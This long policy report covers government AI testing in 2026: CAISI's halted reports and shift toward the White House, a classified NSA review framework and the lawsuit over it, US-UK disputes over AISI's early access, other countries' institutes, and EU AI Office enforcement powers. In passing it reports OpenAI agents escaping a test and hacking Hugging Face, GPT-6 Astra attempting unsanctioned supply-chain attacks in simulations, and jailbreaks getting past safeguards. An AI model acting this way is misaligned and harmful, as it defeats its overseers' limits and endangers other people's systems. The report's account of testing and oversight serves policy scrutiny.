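Also in June, the Commerce Department used a little-known export control power to make Anthropic take its Mythos and Fable models off the market. It lifted the ban at the end of the month, once Lutnick was satisfied with the company's security plans. So the US government, unlike the British one, has stopped a frontier model. But 张 reports that CAISI, the department's own specialist in testing such models, did not play a central role. When the White House set up a programme called Gold Eagle in July to coordinate information about software vulnerabilities, officials named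 the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

Fall resigned that same month, after three months in the job. His departure left CAISI without a permanent head (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Nobody gave a reason for it (Collins, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story by Garance Burke carried by ABC News. The story does not report an answer. By then, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A developer may well want a stronger government tester, since a single federal body that knows its models could be easier to deal with than several new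 regulators.

CAISI has continued to publish some research, although the AP wrote in November that it had stopped. NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August, and, between those assessments, an entry on joint work with AISI. CAISI has also published the October practices and the November draft. The halt seems to have mainly affected reports about leading American models. The public saw little of this work even before June. NIST's list includes only a handful of the 40 or more evaluations that CAISI had completed by May.

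There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help a criminal choose which model to use. But that risk applies at least as strongly to Chinese open-weight models, which a criminal can run without a company watching, and CAISI kept reporting on those. Confidentiality explains the pattern better, because CAISI needs American developers' consent to see their unreleased models, and they may be less willing to give it if the results become public. CAISI has no such reason to withhold results about Z.ai's models.

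But AISI also depends on consent, and it still publishes findings on named American models. Americans who want to read a government's tests of these models can therefore get them from the British government.

### A new line to the White House

On 12 October 2026 the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised the story. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage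 CAISI six months earlier.

The AP gave a slightly different account on 8 November. Two former government officials told Burke that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. The White House did not answer Burke's specific questions about CAISI. Some shift towards the White House is likely, because both stories describe one and they rely on different kinds of source. It is less clear whether anyone has formally changed the chain of command. An informal arrangement would be harder to examine, because there may be no written record of who can give CAISI's staff orders.

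Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise decisions on issues from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that CAISI's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such decisions. Others expect that being closer to the president will bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

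CAISI had little formal independence even before anyone announced a move. It answered to Lutnick, a member of Trump's cabinet, and it had already lost one director within days and reportedly stopped its reports. Moving may still bring its testers closer to politicians. Inside NIST, career scientists with a reputation for careful measurement stand between the two. Kratsios's office works directly on national AI policy, so a damaging report would go to someone with a stake in how that policy looks. Congress may also find it harder to get answers, because presidents can claim a privilege over the advice they receive. It would keep some oversight, since the Senate confirms both Kratsios and Cairncross and committees can call them to testify.

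Britain's AISI is a partial comparison. It kept publishing uncomfortable findings, including its own mistakes, after it moved to the Cabinet Office, so a testing body can work near the head of government and still publish. CAISI's reports reportedly stopped in June, four months before the news of its move. The White House may still be responsible, because according to The Information, Lutnick had invited White House officials in about April to help manage CAISI.

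Both predictions could come true. CAISI might gain a larger budget and more influence over decisions while publishing less, which would suit a president who wanted good private advice and no public embarrassment. A larger budget alone would therefore not prove the critics wrong. A better test is whether CAISI resumes its reports on American models and whether any are unfavourable. Readers could then compare its findings with AISI's on the same model. A single difference might come from different tests or model versions, but if CAISI's reports were consistently milder, the more likely explanation would be that CAISI was softening them.

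Earlier drafts would be stronger evidence because they would show whether someone outside the testing team had changed a conclusion. A congressional committee or the Commerce Department's inspector general could ask for them. One test of the hopeful reading is whether CAISI's work has changed a decision, such as by delaying a release or prompting a new safeguard. CAISI could have had that kind of influence on the June ban on Anthropic's models, but it played only a marginal role.

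The best chance of getting these facts may come in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House of Representatives. Zoe Lofgren expects to lead its Science Committee, which oversees nearly all federal research, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026). As chair, she could hold hearings and subpoena the access agreements, the June instruction and the drafts. She has said the committee has "a lot to cover", and CAISI will have to compete for its time with the administration's cuts to science. In early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI's announcements had no entry on a permanent director or a new reporting line.

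## The classified US framework for testing models' hacking ability

CAISI leads the US government's unclassified tests of AI models. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump assigned classified tests of hacking ability to the NSA, the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. These tests cover only cyber capabilities, so they would not identify a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

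Trump issued the order under his general authority as president, and it names no statute that covers the testing of AI models. It is as easy to revoke as Biden's order was.

### From a secret benchmark to trusted partners

The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a procedure with four steps:

1. Officials design a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA share responsibility for this work, and the NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials.
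2. A developer asks the government whether a model that it is still building meets the definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

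For the last three steps, the order refers only to "the Federal Government", not a specific agency. Records from a later lawsuit suggest that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, plays a large part in choosing the partners.

The government can get access up to 30 days before a developer's partners do, but a developer could offer a single day and stay within the order's wording. None of the steps requires government approval for a release, and section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for a mandatory licence. A model that crosses the threshold can still be released, but in stages, which gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers have the same tool. Elsewhere, the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get this kind of help.

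The order leaves out important details. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that the system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding.

### What the August framework added

The agencies had 60 days to turn this outline into a working framework. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that they had met the deadline, but the official would not reveal the framework's contents. The official said that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a nonprofit's later lawsuit for the text, quotes the remark.

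OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft of the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The benchmark and the thresholds were classified.

The main publicly known addition is an exemption for lower-cost open models, which Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* two days after the announcement. It spares small developers a review designed for the largest companies. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, whereas a developer can switch off a closed one, so a review before release would be more useful for open models. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by only months in hacking, which suggests that the exemption will matter more with time unless the framework limits it to weaker models.

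Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, complained that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. If the exemption covers them, they lose little by not seeing the rules. A new company with a closed model is at a greater disadvantage because it has to plan its release without information its larger rivals have.

### How voluntary the framework is

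A developer that ignores the framework breaks no law. But the government also buys AI models, decides whether companies may export sensitive technology, and can restrict a product on national security grounds. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A company hoping to win contracts to supply those models has a reason to cooperate with the framework, even if no official links the two.

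The government used this last power ten days after the order, when it banned Anthropic's models. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, sent Anthropic a directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, the company had ninety minutes to comply, and the bureau relied on a power that nobody had used before to control access to an AI model.

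Export controls restrict foreigners' access to technology, but Americans lost access to the models too. According to *The Captured Exception*, by the blogger harmoniousdiscourse, Anthropic reported that it had no realistic way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The process for restoring access looked much like the procedure in the order. Mythos 5 returned first to "trusted partners" designated by government agencies, and the public did not learn their names or how officials had picked them. The bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 1 July, in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, that users could expect both models back. Protect Democracy also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to government-vetted partners.

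These events show that officials could force a staged release when they wanted one, and every developer later invited to take part in the framework knew this. They do not prove that the government punished Anthropic for refusing to volunteer, since the framework did not yet exist. The government was also an Anthropic customer, and Nextgov, which published Kelley and DiMolfetta's story, reported in June that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 in a supply chain dispute with the company.

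Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes further, describing the executive branch as choosing which companies can release their products. The public evidence supports a narrower claim. Officials have cleared particular customers for early access and once forced a company to withdraw its models, but no public record shows them refusing a release under the framework itself. It is unknown whether a developer could decline without consequences, because no company is publicly known to have tried.

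### The NSA director's two roles

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu objected to the NSA's role. On her reading of the order, the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She argues that the framework is less credible because no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. A threshold that is too high would let dangerous models through without review, while a benchmark that overstates a model's abilities would delay a harmless one.

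The order is less clear than this suggests about who judges each model. It gives the director "such a determination" right after a passage about setting the threshold, so the phrase may refer only to that. It then leaves the judgement of each model to the federal government in general. The framework may specify who makes that judgement, but it is secret. Liu's reading is still the most likely, because the NSA runs the classified tests and other agencies would have little basis for overruling its result.

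Combining the two roles is a problem mainly because it comes with secrecy. Regulators commonly combine them, as NHTSA does, but NHTSA's standards are public and a carmaker can contest its findings. Executive Order 14409 gives developers neither protection. Under its final section, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

The NSA is also not a neutral judge of how long others should wait for a model with powerful hacking abilities, because it may want to use the model itself. It breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones, and the Congressional Research Service expects the review window to give agencies time to examine models for both purposes.

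Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that the government pays for these centers and contractors run them. They exist partly to give agencies objective technical advice. Liu's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. A center would assess the evaluation, but federal officials would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud computing services in a similar way through its FedRAMP program.

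The centers depend on the government for money rather than on the developers whose models they would assess, because their contracts restrict outside work. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so a center that got most of its income from the department might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark was poor. Even so, this would be better than having no second opinion, and the government could reduce the problem by choosing a center that another department sponsors, or by sending the center's assessments to Congress as well as to the NSA. An extra assessor would also take up some of the 30 days, which Liu considers manageable.

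She also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company that failed to qualify could then see which criterion it had missed. At present it cannot tell whether officials judged its security too weak, preferred a competitor or never considered it.

### What secrecy protects

There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. If the NSA published its threshold, attackers would learn which abilities the government considers dangerous, and could look for models that fell just below the threshold and had escaped review. A developer that knew the threshold might train a model to score slightly under it. The test questions have to stay secret too, as DualChem's do.

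A list of trusted partners is also sensitive. Thieves could use it to learn which organisations had an unreleased model and start with the one with the weakest security. The developers would also object, because the list would reveal their customers.

These arguments do not easily apply to procedural rules. An attacker gains little from knowing how long a review lasts, which official signs the decision or how a company can dispute it. Protect Democracy asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for access, but says it does not want the classified benchmark or thresholds. Of the items requested, only the participants' names raise a serious security problem.

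Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on the incident, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis. Outside researchers could use both to improve their tests, but they could not find out whether the government's framework checked for this kind of failure. Classification also does not keep the information safe by itself, and the Congressional Research Service points out that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems gives attackers an attractive target.

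### The lawsuit over a seven-page document

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days. On 1 September the group sued that office, the White House science office, the Commerce Department's export bureau and the Treasury. It argued that a slow answer would be useless because new models were coming out every few weeks or months. A week later more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

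The science office responded quickly, with 132 pages of records. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly everything in them was blacked out. The records showed little except that Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government in September and narrowed its request to four kinds of record. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused on 30 October to hand over the key documents. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and said it could not release any part of them.

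The refusal came with an index that describes each record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The only record about its legal authority is a May draft of the executive order, with discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

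The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The government justifies withholding the messages by saying that the partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had sent to the cyber director's office. If so, a rural hospital that is not already a developer's customer may have little chance of being picked.

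Some of the government's grounds look weaker than others. It cited the national security exemption for the framework, but that exemption covers only properly classified information, and a government official had called the framework unclassified in August. Officials may have classified the document later, or it may contain classified passages. The government also cited an exemption that protects, among other things, advice given before a decision, which fits the draft order better than a finished framework already in use. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

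### Who can still look inside

In a FOIA case, a judge may read the disputed documents in private and order the government to release some or all of them. Judges usually defer to officials on national security, but they can check whether the government has actually classified a document and whether it could black out a few lines instead of seven pages. The judge would decide only what the public may read, not whether the NSA chose a sensible threshold.

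A developer would find it hard to get a court to review the substance of a directive. The order gives developers no enforceable rights, and the main export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency action. A developer could still argue that a directive violated the Constitution, but it probably couldn't do so within ninety minutes.

Congressional committees can see more than the public. The intelligence committees hold closed hearings and have staff with security clearances, and the law requires the president to keep them informed of intelligence activities. The administration might argue that testing a company's model is not an intelligence activity, but the armed services committees also oversee the NSA because it is part of the Department of Defense. Any of these committees could ask for the threshold, the results and the names of the partners.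 They could also ask an independent expert with a clearance to judge the benchmark. Their members cannot tell voters what they learn from classified briefings, so the public would have to trust them as well as the NSA.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can also read classified files. The NSA's inspector general could check whether the agency applied its threshold consistently, and the Commerce Department's could examine the June directive to Anthropic. Both report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency. But the president can remove them, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. The White House has no inspector general, so none oversees the cyber director's office or its choice of partners.

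Congress also has some leverage over Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the same order created. Companies share information with it under legal protections from a 2015 law, which Congress has to keep renewing. When Gold Eagle started in July, a senior official said that without a renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Lawmakers could make the next renewal conditional on seeing the framework.

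## Which government tests a model first

In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that cleared trusted partners for early access, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The administration reportedly dropped the request in October. The US government is not a party to AISI's agreements with the companies, but it could still interrupt AISI's access to their models.

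### What AISI did and did not receive

On 1 September, before the request became public, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved US organisations without giving it to AISI first. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

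AISI still had some access to the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, so AISI's staff could try it as ordinary customers. But they did not have access before the release, or to a version without the filters, which block many of the hacking and biology requests that AISI most needs to test.

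That same week, AISI did get OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6 Astra. It tested Astra with the filters off before the public release on 3 September, and later published its findings in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people build into their own. Astra attempted such attacks without permission more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", according to Jones, so a model's danger doesn't by itself explain why AISI got Astra and not Mythos 5.1.

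On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked for a US review of models before the UK AI Security Institute tests them, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises both stories. A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before the models went to partners. The official also gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy with every new frontier model.

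The policy may well be older than September, since American delays to British access had already come up at the July hearing on AISI. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) goes further and attributes Anthropic's refusal over Mythos 5.1 to the White House's request. That is possible but unproven, because newspapers reported the refusal two weeks before they reported the request, and the date of the request is not public. Some American involvement is likely, since Anthropic linked wider access to its talks with the government, and the cyber director's office was clearing partners for other models that summer.

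The evidence about the three models released on 22 September is weaker. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test them, but neither company confirmed this. The models were already publicly available when the story appeared, so AISI could at least examine those versions.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, repeated the report, but Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Butcher, also citing the Telegraph, credited lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister, and said the renewed access covered Google DeepMind as well. Neither article says whether AISI then received Mythos 5.1.

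AISI's own work is better evidence that access resumed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced those models on 9 November, and 凤凰网 reported that AISI had tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. AISI was therefore testing an Anthropic model before its release again less than a month after the reported reversal. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) also refers to AISI's pre-deployment testing of frontier models since May, but does not give dates for each model.

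The order of testing is less certain for OpenAI's models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests of both models with their cyber safeguards off. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, and each model broke through its defences in every completed run. AISI therefore had more than a normal customer's access to GPT-6.2 Astra, but it may have started testing only after the release. It is also unknown whether American agencies tested the November models first. The US may have allowed Britain access again while still testing models first itself.

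### Two consents instead of one

The US has a reasonable case for testing models first. A model that is good at hacking may reveal weaknesses in US systems, and every extra organisation that holds it before release gives thieves another target. AISI's testing accident in July could have added to officials' caution, although the official quoted by Politico did not mention it.

Governments can also test a model together instead of one after another. dig.watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* reports that in November 2024 the British and American institutes jointly evaluated the biological, cyber and software abilities of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that jailbreaks could draw out answers that the safeguards should have stopped. Joint tests would save time, which matters because the American framework allows the government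 up to 30 days with a model before other partners get it. If the company releases the model soon afterwards, Britain has only a few days to test it, so the delay can amount to a refusal of access.

The request apparently had no legal force, but both companies had good reason to comply. Anthropic had seen in June that the Commerce Department could use export controls to take its models off the market within hours. Giving a model to foreign testers can count as an export, so officials could probably have turned the request into an order.

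This weakens the argument that a British law would secure AISI's access. Such a law would still stop a company from withdrawing by choice. But if the US government prohibited the transfer, the company would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. The EU, which can legally demand access to models, could face the same conflict. A country can avoid this conflict only if it has its own developers, or if companies value its market enough to lobby the US government on its behalf.

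The dispute also left a gap in accountability. MPs can summon Narayan to ask why AISI missed a model, but they cannot summon the American official who made the request. The public has seen neither the request nor its withdrawal. Congress could ask the cyber director's office for both, but its members have little reason to spend time on a British problem.

According to Butcher, Narayan was preparing in October to announce tougher rules that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. Those rules would not require any developer to share a model. Burnham has also promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek common international safety standards, but he needs American agreement for that too.

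### The international network

Britain and the US both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network could do nothing about their dispute, because it has no procedure for settling disputes and cannot make a member share a model. The other eight members at its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore.

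The network's main practical work has been three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it added facts missing from a text it was given.

Singapore led the second exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. Both an AI judge and human reviewers graded the answers. The safeguards and the AI judge were both more reliable in some languages than in others. A tester who works only in English, or who uses an AI judge that is unreliable in the language being tested,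 could therefore miss a weakness that affects millions of people.

The third exercise, which AISI lists under July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents consistently, so the results are limited evidence of how safe any particular model was. The work is still useful because institutes can't safely rely on each other's scores if the same agent can score differently depending on the tools or number of attempts each institute allows.

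The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so no developer could refuse access. That made it easy for countries such as Kenya to take part, but also meant the tests could not give early warning about a closed model. The US helped lead the pilot, but the reports on the next two exercises do not name it as a participant.

### Institutes in six other countries

Most governments put their institute inside an existing organisation. This is quick and needs no new law, but it leaves the institute without powers over developers.

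| Country | Start | Host | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency | Government decision |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation and a research grant |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal department | Government decision |
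| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory | Government decision, later a provision in the AI Basic Act |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that works through universities and other partners | Government decision |
| China | February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of universities, laboratories and state research bodies | No regulatory powers of its own |

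South Korea has gone furthest in writing AI safety into law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute and requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a local representative. But the Act does not require anyone to give the institute a model before release. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer.

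China separates the two jobs more sharply than the other five do. The association mainly represents Chinese AI safety researchers in dealings with other countries, while the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, controls access to the market. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details with the regulator. These checks largely concern political content. A foreign institute that cooperates with the association is therefore not dealing with the body that can keep a product off the market.

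Japan's institute relies heavily on part-time staff, including some of its leaders, who keep their jobs in industry, according to dig.watch. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, presented this as a way to stay close to the technology, but some of the staff may work for companies with an interest in the institute's conclusions. Canada gave its institute C$50 million and divided the research between government projects and a programme run by CIFAR, a research charity. A bill that would have regulated some AI systems in Canada lapsed in January 2025, so the institute has no AI regulator to pass its findings to.

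### What a country without large developers can get

Britain is the most encouraging example for such a country, because it has obtained early access mainly by being useful to the companies. Its approach will be hard to copy because AISI has a large budget, many specialist staff and a close relationship with British intelligence. According to Narayan, no other country outside the US had similar access in July, although Japan, Canada and Singapore already had institutes.

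Open-weight models are the easiest to get. Any institute with enough computing power can download one, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as it likes. The best of these models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so a government can learn from such tests roughly what criminals can do when no company is monitoring them, but not what the next closed model will be able to do.

Anyone who pays can also use released closed models, although a normal subscription comes with the filters on. Kenya's institute could still use a subscription to check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Kiswahili. It might do this better than AISI or CAISI, because it can find more people who speak the language and know how local people would use the answer. A small institute could offer this expertise to developers, who may give its testers more time or access in return.

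A government could also refuse to buy models for its schools and hospitals unless the developer shared test results. CAISI's work for federal buyers makes this kind of condition possible in the US. A small country's threat to ban a model outright is less credible, because the ban may hurt the country's own businesses more than the developer. Several countries acting together would have more influence. For information it can't get in these ways, a small country depends on what larger countries choose to share.

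### Relying on another country's test

Institutes can share tests in several ways, from comparing methods to accepting each other's conclusions. Britain and the US agreed in April 2024 to exchange information and carry out joint tests, which led to their joint testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that year. Under mutual recognition, the most demanding arrangement, each country treats the other's result as if its own testers had produced it. The EU and the US already do this with inspections of medicine factories, so they do not normally both need to inspect the same factory in Ireland.

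Applying this to AI would mean that developers faced fewer requests, fewer organisations handled frontier models, and a country like Kenya did not have to build its own cyber ranges. In 2023 Robert Trager of Oxford University and colleagues proposed going further, with an international organisation that would certify countries' oversight of civilian AI. Participating states would restrict imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. This would give governments a commercial reason to supervise their developers properly, but states would first have to agree on what counts as proper supervision, and the most powerful of them could refuse to join.

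Secrecy is a serious obstacle even to the simpler plan. Inspectors of medicine factories can read each other's rules and reports, but the NSA's benchmark and threshold are classified. An institute told only that a model fell below the threshold would not know how dangerous a model the NSA was willing to allow. The US could show the details to close intelligence partners such as Britain, Canada and Australia. It is much less likely to show them to Kenya or India, so a system of recognition might work less well for countries like these, which need it more than the close partners do.

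Governments also have reasons to make the final judgement themselves. American testers would naturally check first for dangers to American systems. If a British minister accepted their result and a hospital then suffered a serious attack, the minister would have to explain to Parliament a test that no British official had seen.

The institutes would have trouble even deciding what to recognise. AISI's results have no pass mark, unlike an inspection of a medicine factory, which either meets the rules or does not. They describe what a particular version of a model could do in a particular set-up, and the developer may change the model or its filters before launch. For now, institutes would gain more from sharing full reports, including the model version, the safeguards in place and the failed attempts. An institute in another country could then repeat a few of the tests on the released model,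 and if its results differed, it would know to investigate further.

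## The EU AI Office and its legal powers over model developers

The EU can legally require the access to AI models that British and American testers get by agreement. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to make developers of general-purpose AI models hand over documents, open their models to testers, and change or withdraw the models. It can fine developers that refuse. The Commission's AI Office does this work under the AI Act of 2024, which applies in every member state and covers any company that offers a model there, wherever the company is based.

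Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the power to enforce them. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate other models. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. Models on the market before August 2025 are exempt from full enforcement until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This exemption makes little difference for the most advanced models, because companies replace them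 every few months.

### From a letter to a recall

The mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, or for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false, incomplete or misleading answer (European Commission, *Article 91*). A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write. Before making a request, the AI Office can hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer.

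The AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 if the answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to demand access through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to a model) or by other technical means, including the source code. Independent experts can run the tests for the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that a separate regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, covers how developers must give access and how the Commission picks the experts. The law firm CMS noted that a draft of this regulation also allowed the Commission to demand a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. With the weights, testers could study a closed model as freely as an open-weight one.

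AISI gets some of this by agreement, usually before release. The AI Office's power to get it before release is less certain. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. But the Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far those duties extend to a model still in testing.

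Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to meet its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model, according to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. The Act calls these demands "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined. A developer could recall a closed model by switching it off for European customers, but it could not recall copies of an open-weight model.

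A demand to reduce a risk also requires that an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The number of evaluations the AI Office can carry out therefore limits how often the Commission can use this power. During a structured dialogue, a developer can also avoid a demand by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request for information properly, refuses access to a model or ignores a demand for changes. A developer can therefore be fined for withholding information even if its model is safe. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

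For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the higher limit of €15 million applies, which is 7.5% of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, smaller companies can be fined a larger share of their turnover. The Commission has to set the actual fine according to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

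A fine of €1.2 billion would far exceed South Korea's maximum, but it equals only about eleven days of that company's sales. A large developer probably has more to fear from a recall, which could keep its model off the market throughout the EU.

### How a warning reaches the Office

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, created by the Act, can alert the AI Office to problems. The panel first met in summer 2026. Under Article 90, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group and the Commission has not put it there. Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* specifies that the alert must give reasons. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* states that at least a simple majority of the members must support it, which means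 at least 31 of the 60.

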